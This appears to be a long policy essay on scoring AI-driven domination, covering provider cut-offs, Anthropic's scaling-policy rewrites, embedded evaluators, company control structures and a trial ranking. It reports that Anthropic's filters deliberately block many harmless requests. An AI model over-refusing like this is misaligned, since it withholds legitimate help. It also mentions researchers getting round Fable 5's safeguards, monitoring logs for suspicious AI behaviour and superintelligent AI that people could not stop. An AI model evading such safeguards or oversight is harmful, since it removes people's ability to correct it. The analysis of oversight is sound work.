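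*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived instead of cutting it off, and that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, in return for stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays speculation that OpenAI wanted to keep a popular customer before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, but neither company has confirmed this.

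So the case can't show what Cursor's users would have done without OpenAI. It may still be evidence of OpenAI's power, because OpenAI got stronger protections after threatening a cut-off that it never carried out. SpaceX might have agreed to those protections anyway, but a researcher who counted only actual cut-offs would miss the case.

OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, but Cursor didn't get it until December. Some developers who wanted Astra may have left Cursor for rival editors in the meantime, and the number who left might still help show how much they depended on Cursor. Finding that number would take usage figures from several editors.

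AI Central describes two earlier cases. In June 2025 Anthropic restricted access for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI. In all three cases the customer was a competitor of the provider or seemed likely to join one. Competitors usually have their own models to use instead. A law firm is much less likely to be cut off but would have more to lose, so the known cases are a poor guide to how a cut-off would affect ordinary customers.

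### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern time, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using the model, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. It could not check users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched the model off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

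Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the shutdown, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, so NDTV's description of a shock to businesses that had built critical operations around AI seems exaggerated. The episode is evidence of what happens when a provider's newest model disappears, which is much milder than losing the provider.

Few customers seem to have left. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, it would be "wildly overstating it" to claim that everyone switched, but many companies had begun to take running their own models seriously. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and later recovered.

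Low switching is hard to interpret. Customers may have stayed because the older models were good enough, in which case they didn't depend much on Fable 5, or because moving to another provider was too expensive, in which case they depended heavily on Anthropic. As in the pay studies, it would help to have a comparison group, such as Anthropic's customers who had not started using Fable 5 in its first three days, to set against those who had.

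Some evidence supports the first explanation. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it tested eight other models on the one vulnerability for which Amazon's researchers had obtained working attack code. All eight, including models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration. But Anthropic was trying to show that the government had overreacted, and one task is weak evidence about the work customers were doing.

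The assessor should also count the US government as a power-holder, because Anthropic did not choose to suspend the model. Moving to OpenAI would have done little to reduce an Indian software company's dependence on the US government, which had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). To measure that dependence, the assessor should leave out every American provider and work out the cost of moving to a foreign or open-weight model.

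Both cases show why notice matters. Suppose the insurer needs three weeks and $10,000 to test a new model, and would have to pay temporary staff $2,000 a day to sort letters if its current model stopped working. With 76 days' notice, it can finish the tests before it loses the old model, so leaving costs $10,000. With 90 minutes' notice, it must also pay temporary staff for 21 days, which raises the cost to $52,000. The exit cost should therefore be calculated twice, once for the notice in the contract and once for a sudden loss.

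### Who owns the computing power

AI companies depend on other companies too. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a start-up that develops open models, agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division $150 million a month until the end of 2029 for chips in its Colossus 2 data centre. After the first three months, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. People can run open-weight models without relying on the company that trained them, but Reflection still rents hardware from a competitor.

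Anthropic has a similar arrangement and pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to Clubic. SpaceX also offers Anthropic's models to Cursor's users. Each company could hurt the other, so an assessor should score dependence in each direction separately, as with Emerson's pairs. A ranking by size alone would miss that SpaceX has some power over a rival that sells much more AI.

When a company rents out computing power, how much it controls depends on the period considered. Suppose a company owns 30% of a country's AI chips and rents half of them to competitors on 90 days' notice. Over the next month it controls the use of 15%, but over the next year it could take back control of the full 30%. The chips' location also matters, because the government there may be able to order the owner to switch them off. Journalists have reported prices and notice periods for individual contracts, but these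 reports don't add up to totals by company or country.

### Capability that nobody can buy

Market shares measure what companies sell, so they miss capabilities that companies reserve for selected users. In September 2026 OpenAI limited Astra's full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and gave ordinary customers a version without them. In June Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected partners, who use it to defend software against attack. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

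Even Fable 5's paying customers get a weaker model than Anthropic has, and outsiders can't easily measure the difference. Filters check customers' requests, and when a filter blocks one, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, and it acknowledges that the filters it installed after the June order block them more often during ordinary programming.

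This makes the open-weight lag a misleading measure of power. An open model might be four months behind the best product on sale and much further behind what that product's developer uses internally. More importantly, a system that finds flaws in software exposes everyone whose bank or hospital runs that software. Many have never bought anything from the system's developer, so they aren't counted in its market share and have no contract to cancel.

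Companies may have good reasons for withholding such abilities. Selling Mythos 5 to everyone would give the same power to many more people, some of them criminals. But good reasons don't lower a domination score any more than a master's kindness does. The assessor should record what the restricted system can do beyond the best public one, who has access, and who decides. Who decides can change quickly. On 26 June the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, while foreign partners were still waiting at the end of the month. Those partners depended on decisions in Washington and at Anthropic for one of the best tools for defending their own systems.

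The table lists the best evidence available in December 2026 for each kind of data. The first five rows concern dependency and the last three concern the imbalance of power.

| What to observe | Best current evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Near-substitutes | Ramp's payment records, summer 2026, in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, and Sečkár | Large corporations, and what customers would do if a provider disappeared |
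| Lag of open-weight models | Epoch AI, May 2026: four months | What the lag costs each kind of customer, and comparison with unreleased models |
| Cost of switching | OpenAI's prices and documentation, December 2026, in TecAdmin | What customers spend on testing and on rebuilding fine-tuned models |
| Notice | OpenAI, August 2026: 76 days for Cursor | Other large customers' contracts |
| Share of work on one provider | Cursor's chief executive, August 2026, in International Business Times: 5% | Independent confirmation, and how the share varies between users |
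| Ownership of computing power | Reported rental contracts, June and December 2026, in Axios and Clubic | Totals by company and country |
| Provider's reliance on one customer | Cursor's revenue, August 2026, in AI Central, which gives only a rough estimate | What each customer pays |
| Capability kept from the market | Anthropic, June 2026, and OpenAI's limits on Astra, September 2026 | Outside tests of what the restricted systems can do |

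Much of this data comes from companies with a stake in the results, or from newsletters that repeat their claims. Only Epoch AI's estimate comes from a research institute. Ramp's records are also useful because they show what customers did rather than what they said in a survey.

### Could economists measure this the way they measured employers?

Thousands of small customers buy the same AI models at published prices, so researchers can compare them, much as economists have compared workers. This is harder for the largest customers, because OpenAI typically negotiates custom contracts with partners of SpaceX's size and there are too few such partners to compare.

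Providers hold most of the records of customers leaving them. Leaving is also harder to define than in a labour market, because a customer can use several providers at once and move its work gradually, while a worker usually quits one job for another. The closest equivalent to a resignation is a fall in the share of a customer's spending that goes to one provider.

With such records, researchers could estimate how customers respond to prices. If a provider charges p, serving each unit costs it c, and customers buy Q(p), its profit is (p − c) × Q(p). Write e for the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%. The most profitable price then satisfies:

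(p − c)/p = 1/e

This is the wage formula applied to a seller. If a 10% price rise would drive away about 40% of sales, e is 4 and a quarter of the price is profit, while if it would drive away only 20%, e is 2 and half of the price is profit. A provider that keeps its prices low to attract customers may make much less profit, but a low e would still indicate dependence, just as an employer can have monopsony power under a minimum wage. As with Fable 5 and Opus 5, researchers would have to count customers who move to the same company's cheaper model as having stayed.

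The closest equivalent to an outside change in pay is the retirement of a model, which forces some customers to switch models and leaves others unaffected. OpenAI retired GPT-5 in December 2026 but had set no date for the newer GPT-5.2. Suppose that, in the six months after the announcement, 30% of GPT-5's customers moved most of their spending to another company, compared with 10% of GPT-5.2's. The 20-point gap would suggest that about a fifth of GPT-5's customers had been staying partly because of the work of testing a replacement. Customers on older models may also differ in other ways, such as paying less attention to the market, so researchers would need to compare how often each group had changed companies before the announcement.

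Money works as a common unit for the insurer because all its losses from a change of provider appear in its accounts. It doesn't work for Astra's restricted functions, which have no market price because OpenAI does not sell them to the public. An attacker could also use them to steal the records of a hospital patient, who is not choosing between providers. For capabilities like these, an assessor would need test results showing what the restricted system can do that the best public model can't, and an estimate of how much an attack would harm the people exposed to it.

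## Data on what constrains those who control frontier AI

The danger a restricted AI system poses to a hospital patient depends partly on what stops its developer from releasing it or using it against someone. An assessor can find out by applying the seven questions about arbitrariness to the developer. Anthropic is a good first case because it has published a detailed safety policy and changed it several times, and its filings for a stock market listing describe who controls the company.

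### A pledge the company could withdraw

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version required the company to pause if safeguards weren't ready when a model was about to reach the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

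Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to delay in two situations. Both concern only "highly capable" models, such as ones that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

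Anthropic says it made the change because a developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe, since the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

The rewrite shows that the old pledge was a weak constraint, though changing it may have been wise. Anthropic withdrew the pledge on the grounds that keeping it might become too burdensome, which is when a constraint matters. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, but doesn't need the trust's consent. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public has no right to the kind of advance notice that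 Cursor was owed before losing OpenAI's models.

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between February and July, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers of the company's risk reports, which describe the dangers of its models. In July it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees.

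Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page some ways in which it fell short of the policy during the first year. In one minor case, it finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. The company reported the lapse itself and judged the risk to be minimal, and a longer interval may allow better tests. But a deadline is a weak constraint on a company that can extend it after missing it.

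### Who checks

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training and question staff. Evaluators could learn far more this way than by testing a finished model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other settings.

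Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company. Accenture might not meet that requirement, but it doesn't apply to embedded evaluators.

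The companies and evaluators also disagreed about what evaluators may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control in early October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports.

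Staff are another possible check. Anthropic promises to accept anonymous reports of breaches and protect those who make them. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The contracts and messages would help settle the dispute. Until it is settled, an assessor should not treat the dismissals as proof of retaliation, or assume that OpenAI staff feel free to talk to evaluators.

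Embedded evaluators score at most 1 out of 2 on who enforces the rules, because the company they check chooses and pays them. Anthropic is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, which could justify a higher score once one of them publishes a finding that the company dislikes.

### The accord and the law

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single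 testing method.

The signatories later agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. The deadlines make the accord easier to test, because anyone will be able to ask whether each company has hired an auditor. The consequences for a company that misses a deadline will be better evidence of whether the accord constrains its signatories than the text of the accord.

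Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the regulator of American stockbrokers. Such a body would improve on company policies because no company could change its rules alone. But the members would fund and staff it unless someone else did, and regular meetings would make it easier for them to act together against outsiders.

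A law is harder for a company to escape than its own policy, because the company can lobby against a law but can't repeal it. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovAI notes that company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for both of these and for California's SB 53. Anthropic handles its legal duties in documents separate from its scaling policy, so rewriting the policy doesn't remove those duties.

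How much a law constrains a company depends on what breaking it would cost. Suppose a company would earn $400 million by releasing a model six weeks early, breaking a law that carries a $30 million fine, and the regulator catches half of all breaches. The expected fine is $15 million, so the company expects to gain $385 million by breaking the law. The fine would have to be $800 million to cancel the gain. A regulator that could block the release wouldn't need so large a fine.

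In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, which showed that the government could stop a model. Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI the same month. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the executive order asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The shorter period gives officials less time to find a reason to object.

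### Who can direct the models

A rule about releases doesn't limit what a company does with a model it keeps to itself, and that internal use is the clearer case of possible domination. If criminals misuse a model that Anthropic has sold, Anthropic has exposed people to harm without intending to interfere with them, but someone inside the company who ordered an unreleased model to attack a hospital would be interfering deliberately.

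Control of Anthropic is split between its founders and a trust. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each has one vote on how to use it, so if a simple majority decides, four of them can outvote all public shareholders combined. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, though NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

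The trust's power over the board also exempts Anthropic from some stock exchange rules, including the one requiring an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the company used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee. This does not show that the trust would fail to act in a crisis. To judge that, an assessor would need to know whether it has ever blocked a decision or removed a director against the founders' wishes.

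Day-to-day control depends more on who can use the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model or retrain it. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to grant access only temporarily and to require more than one person's approval, but it called them non-binding. Its current policy includes a plan to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

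Logs help catch an employee who misuses a model, but they restrain a chief executive only if the people who read them can act against him. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry eventually adopt controls that stop even a chief executive from getting around a company's internal rules on use, but it doesn't commit to following that recommendation unless other companies do too.

If a developer can remove a model's refusals, those refusals constrain the developer no more than a policy it can rewrite. Anthropic trains its models on a public document that sets out how they should behave, and the log searches are meant to find training that departs from it. But Anthropic writes that document and does the training, and it already offers selected partners Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5.

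### When a company holds back

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay will last six weeks, until January, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress (Tahiti Infos, *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety work.

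The delay probably costs Anthropic money, and it goes further than the company had promised. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, except by admitting embedded evaluators. But Amodei could choose how long the delay lasts and will help decide whether it has achieved enough. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A domination score counts only what is required, so Anthropic gets no credit for the delay, just as a master gets none for a kind decision.

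| Case | What happened | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing deadline, first year of the policy | Anthropic finished three days late, reported it and doubled the interval | Anthropic |
| Pledge to pause, February 2026 | Anthropic replaced it with conditional commitments | Anthropic |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic switched the model off after a government order | US government |
| New releases, November 2026 | Anthropic delayed them until January | Anthropic |

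Only the June case shows a constraint that held when the company disagreed. But that constraint came from the government, another power-holder, and people can't tell from one order when it will step in again.

A future pause by Anthropic would be better evidence of constraint if a published rule already specified when it must happen and someone outside the company could enforce it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which could include such a rule.

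### One company, several scores

The table below applies the seven questions to Anthropic's power to release a dangerous model, as that power affects a hospital patient who isn't a customer. It covers the company's own policy over one year and leaves out laws and government orders.

| Question | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a rule? | 1 | Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations |
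| Is it public? | 1 | Researchers, officials and staff know the text, but most patients don't |
| Who enforces it? | 1 | The board, and reviewers whom the company pays or selects |
| Can Anthropic change it alone? | 0 | The board can approve a new version at any time |
| Can patients contest a decision? | 0 | The policy gives outsiders no right of appeal |
| Do patients share in making the rules? | 0 | They have no say in the policy or the choice of directors |
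| Does Anthropic pay a price for ignoring what patients want? | 1 | Some recruits and customers prefer a careful company |

The last answer rests partly on Amodei's claim, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that rivals copy responsible practices once job candidates cite them as a reason for choosing Anthropic. A sceptic could answer 0, since the company dropped its pledge to pause and still listed its shares a few months later.

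The scores depend on whose power is being scored and over whom. Amodei needs the board's consent to change the policy, so he gets 1 point on that question, while the company gets 0. Employees can report a breach, and a class of stock gives them votes on limited matters, so an employee gets 1 point on each of the two questions about control.

| Power-holder and subject | Procedural | Control | Interest-tracking |
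|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over a patient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Amodei over a patient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic over an employee | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Higher numbers mean more constraint. A law that Anthropic can't change would raise the procedural score in the first row from 0 to 1, but only for the decisions that the law covers. If an independent regulator then acted against a breach, the answer on enforcement would rise to 2, but the procedural score would stay at 1 until more people knew the rule and it covered more decisions. The control score would not change unless patients could appeal or help make the rule.

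In a comparison of companies, Anthropic's answers are easier to check because it has published so much. A company with no public policy would score 0 on the first question, and an assessor who skipped that question for lack of data would make the company look better than Anthropic.

### What isn't public

Much of the evidence that would change these answers is private, including the evaluators' contracts, the access logs, the names or number of people who can use unrestricted models, and any objections the trust has raised. In its policy, Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but it doesn't promise to publish the results.

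The company also assesses some of its own work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it was almost three months early in meeting a goal for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. It compared an automated system's results with those of programmes that pay outsiders to find such flaws. The comparison may well be sound, but the company set the goal, ran the test and announced the result.

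An outside scorecard based on published documents would have a similar weakness. It could show which companies have rules and which rules are public, but a company could get full marks for a promise it later withdrew. To measure enforcement, the scorers would need to see what happened when a rule conflicted with something the company wanted to do, such as releasing a model on schedule.

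## A trial ranking of concentrations of AI capability

An assessor without inside information about AI developers can still carry out the whole procedure by giving each component a range instead of a single number. The trial below uses illustrative scores for four relationships over one year:

- A frontier AI company and a start-up whose only product runs on the company's models.
- The same company and someone who uses its chatbot.
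- A government with sole access to a frontier cyber capability and one of its residents.
- One of several groups that hold comparable open-weight models and a member of the public who has no dealings with it.

The groups that hold open-weight models have no way of coordinating, so they are not a team and the assessor scores each one separately.

Each component needs a true zero so that the assessor can multiply the three. Dependency is the share of its resources that the subject would lose by leaving the relationship. Arbitrariness, following the procedural conception, is the share of the harmful acts available to the power-holder that no effective, public rule would stop. Imbalance is the share of the subject's resources that the power-holder could take or destroy without ending the relationship, minus what the subject could do in return. It excludes the loss from ending the relationship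 because dependency already covers that.

| Subject | Dependency | Arbitrariness | Imbalance | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0.2–0.5 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.018–0.150 | 0.2–0.5 |
| User | 0–0.2 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.1–0.4 | 0–0.064 | 0–0.2 |
| Resident | 0.8–1 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.8–1 | 0.128–0.800 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Member of the public | 0–0.8 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.1–0.3 | 0–0.168 | 0–0.3 |

The start-up has $300,000 in savings and annual revenue. Rebuilding its product on a rival provider's model might cost $60,000 with notice, or $150,000 if it lost access overnight and customers left. Its contract guarantees some notice, but its current provider can still raise prices, retire models and tighten filters. The provider could also copy the start-up's product, and the start-up could do little in return.

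Most users could switch chatbots in an afternoon, but a freelancer who has built her working life around one might lose a fifth of her resources by switching. The chatbot's provider writes its own terms and can close her account under them, though privacy and consumer law prohibit some abuses. It also holds her private conversations and has some influence over what she believes.

To escape, the resident would have to emigrate, and even then the government could attack her bank and email. It could empty her accounts or publish her medical records. Arbitrariness depends heavily on oversight, ranging from 0.2 if independent judges approve nearly every use under published rules to 0.8 if the rules are secret and the agency polices itself.

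The member of the public has a wide range for dependency because theorists disagree. On Lovett's 2010 account she has no social relationship with the group, so she scores 0. If Bryan is right that people within range of the Soviet general's missiles were dominated, she is too, since she can't move out of reach. The law forbids attacks, but the police may not find the attacker. Imbalance is low because her bank and hospital can defend themselves with models as good as the group's.

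### Which placements survive

The partial ranking doesn't rank any of the six pairs. Better evidence could rank most of them, but the start-up and the user would stay unranked, because the start-up is always at least as dependent as the user, and the user always faces more arbitrary power.

Under the product rule, the resident ranks above the user for every choice of values within the ranges, but no other pair has a fixed order. Under the minimum rule, the resident and the start-up always score at least as high as the user. The ranking looks much more settled at the midpoints of the ranges, where both rules put the resident highest, followed by the start-up, the member of the public and the user.

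Whether the resident ranks first depends mostly on a contested judgement about how far secret oversight constrains the government. If the government's arbitrariness score is at least 0.27, she ranks first under the product whatever the other scores are. Under the minimum, the same result requires a score above 0.5. The partial ranking places her above the start-up when that score reaches 0.5, above the member of the public at 0.7 and above the user at 0.8. The warrants and internal rules that would settle the question are probably classified.

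The results also depend on the conception of arbitrariness. On the control conception, the government might score 0.4 because residents can vote, and the company 0.9 because its customers have no say. The start-up's product would then range from 0.054 to 0.270 and the resident's from 0.256 to 0.400, and the start-up could rank first if the minimum were used instead of the product.

The member of the public could rank anywhere from first to last under the product. If strangers can't dominate her, she scores 0. If they can, and her dependency is 0.8, her score for a single group ranges from 0.024 to 0.168, close to the start-up's range. Five groups at the top of that range would add up to 0.84, more than the government's highest score. Adding overstates the harm, though, because she can only lose her savings once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentrated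 nor widely spread access to AI is automatically safe.

### What market share and computing power would show

Simpler yardsticks give a different order. Suppose the company, the government and each open-weight group have the following made-up shares of model sales and computing power:

| Subject | Power-holder's share of model sales | Power-holder's share of AI computing power | Product at the midpoints |
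|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 30% | 15% | 0.063 |
| User | 30% | 15% | 0.018 |
| Resident | 0% | 2% | 0.405 |
| Member of the public | 1% | 0.5% | 0.040 |

The start-up and the user tie on both measures because a company's share of sales or computing power doesn't reflect its relationship with either of them. The resident comes last on sales because the government doesn't sell its cyber capability. She ranks third on computing power, which is still too low, because attacking a few targets takes far less hardware than serving millions of customers. The member of the public scores low on both because each group is small, though one attacker is enough to harm her.

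If judges began reviewing the government's attacks, neither share would change, but the resident's product could fall from 0.648 to 0.162 with her other scores at their midpoints.

Real concentration figures also vary with what researchers count. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) reports that Nvidia made 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of AI computing capacity. Nvidia's share alone would contribute 6,889 points to the 10,000-point index that economists use to measure employer concentration. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculated the index from business ties between 740 compute and hardware companies, and its result is equivalent to only 540 points. Nvidia sells chips without controlling how buyers use them, so even the higher figure is weak evidence of its power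 over the public.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because the reason it rose matters. For example, a company may gain customers by having a better model. Concentration of computing power is a more useful warning, since it helps to show who could train the next generation of models.

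### Arguments that would change the scores

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that algorithms and the companies behind them already dominate people. One of his examples is a man shopping for an engagement ring who uses a private browser window so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Nobody interferes with him, but he changes his behaviour because of what an algorithm might do. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low, and opening a private window takes almost no effort, so the man's score would be close to zero.

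His answer to the objection that users can leave is more important. People can't avoid data collection without giving up much of the internet, and those who do leave still live under politicians and laws that the platforms influenced. The point about data collection is weaker for chatbots, which are easier to replace than email or search, but the point about political influence applies even to people who never use AI.

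Hamilton also describes how OpenAI cut off Victor Miller, who had used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. If Miller could have rebuilt the candidate on another model, he was not very dependent on OpenAI. But voters had no say in OpenAI's decision about who could stand, which is a reason to score the company's power over elections separately from its power over users.

Lazar (2024) explains in *Automatic Authorities* why individual scores miss this kind of power. A company that shifts each voter's choice only slightly has little power over any of them but might decide a close election. If it changed one vote in 200 among 10 million voters, it would move 50,000 votes. Lazar proposes measuring power by its degree, its scope (how much of someone's life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are under it). The trial includes degree and scope, but concentration appears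 only when the assessor adds up the scores.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar objects to treating digital technology as simply dominating, because many harms come from other users whom the system connects. A company could therefore score low on domination of its users and still run a service on which some users dominate others.

Lazar thinks power can be acceptable, depending on whether it serves justified ends, follows proper procedures and belongs to people with the authority to use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built a contact-tracing system that protected privacy but couldn't support manual tracing by health officials. Lazar argues that even if the companies struck the right balance, the decision belonged to public health authorities. A domination score covers the procedures and part of the question of authority, but not whether the decision was good.

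Other writers worry about AI systems that hold power themselves. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that a superintelligent AI would dominate people however kind it was, since they could not stop it if it changed its mind. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) replies that the same reasoning implies that people should not want God to exist, so anyone who does want that has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. The reply challenges the claim that domination is always worth avoiding, but a friendly superintelligence still scores high for domination.

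*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that a formal right to overrule such a system is worth little if nobody can exercise it in practice. The same could apply to the cyber capability. If judges can't understand what the government's system does, the fact that they sign every warrant isn't enough to justify an arbitrariness score of 0.2.

### Other proposals for measuring AI power

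The closest proposal to the trial is *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 design by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues for measuring power between technology companies, governments, academia and civil society. The index would score each pair on six things: the power-holder's resources, its means of using them, which of the other party's actions it can affect, how much it can change the likelihood of those actions, the costs to the power-holder, and the costs to the other party. They doubt that one total could describe a company's power over everyone, and they have not yet scored any pair.

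As it stands, their index would not measure domination. It covers the exercise of power, so a company that could cut off its customers but never tried might score low. It also has no component for constraint. A diagram defines the cost to the weaker party as the cost of refusing a demand, but the text defines it as the cost of complying. An assessor needs the cost of refusing, which is closer to an exit cost.

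The AI Pluralism Index in Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* (2025) comes closer to measuring arbitrariness on the control conception. It scores developers on participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability to measure how far the people affected can shape AI systems, but it doesn't measure how easily they could leave. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) proposes tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Those figures would show how much influence people were losing to AI, but not who, if anyone, controlled the systems.

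Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a situation in which AI enables a small group to gain power, the group severely disempowers most people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. This definition suits the study of catastrophes, but an assessor who waited for all three conditions would be too late to prevent one.

### How the trial could go wrong

Filling gaps in the data with midpoints rewards secrecy, because a government whose true arbitrariness was 0.8 would score 0.5 by publishing nothing. It is better to report the whole range and name the record that would narrow it, such as a count of the warrants that judges refused.

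Power-holders can also manipulate the indicators. A company might publish strict rules that it can rewrite, or offer a data-export button that leaves out most of what a customer needs. Assessors can check who is able to change the rules, and can test how hard it is to leave by moving a real account to a rival and recording the time, money and data lost.

Assessors may disagree even with the same evidence. Suppose two of them answer the seven questions about arbitrariness for 20 relationships and agree on 112 of the 140 answers, or 80%. If each gives 0 points 70% of the time, 1 point 20% and 2 points 10%, they would agree on 54% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

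(0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Weighted kappa can count a disagreement between scores of 0 and 2 as worse than one between 0 and 1. The assessors should also compare their rankings of the relationships, since small differences in their answers can reverse the order.

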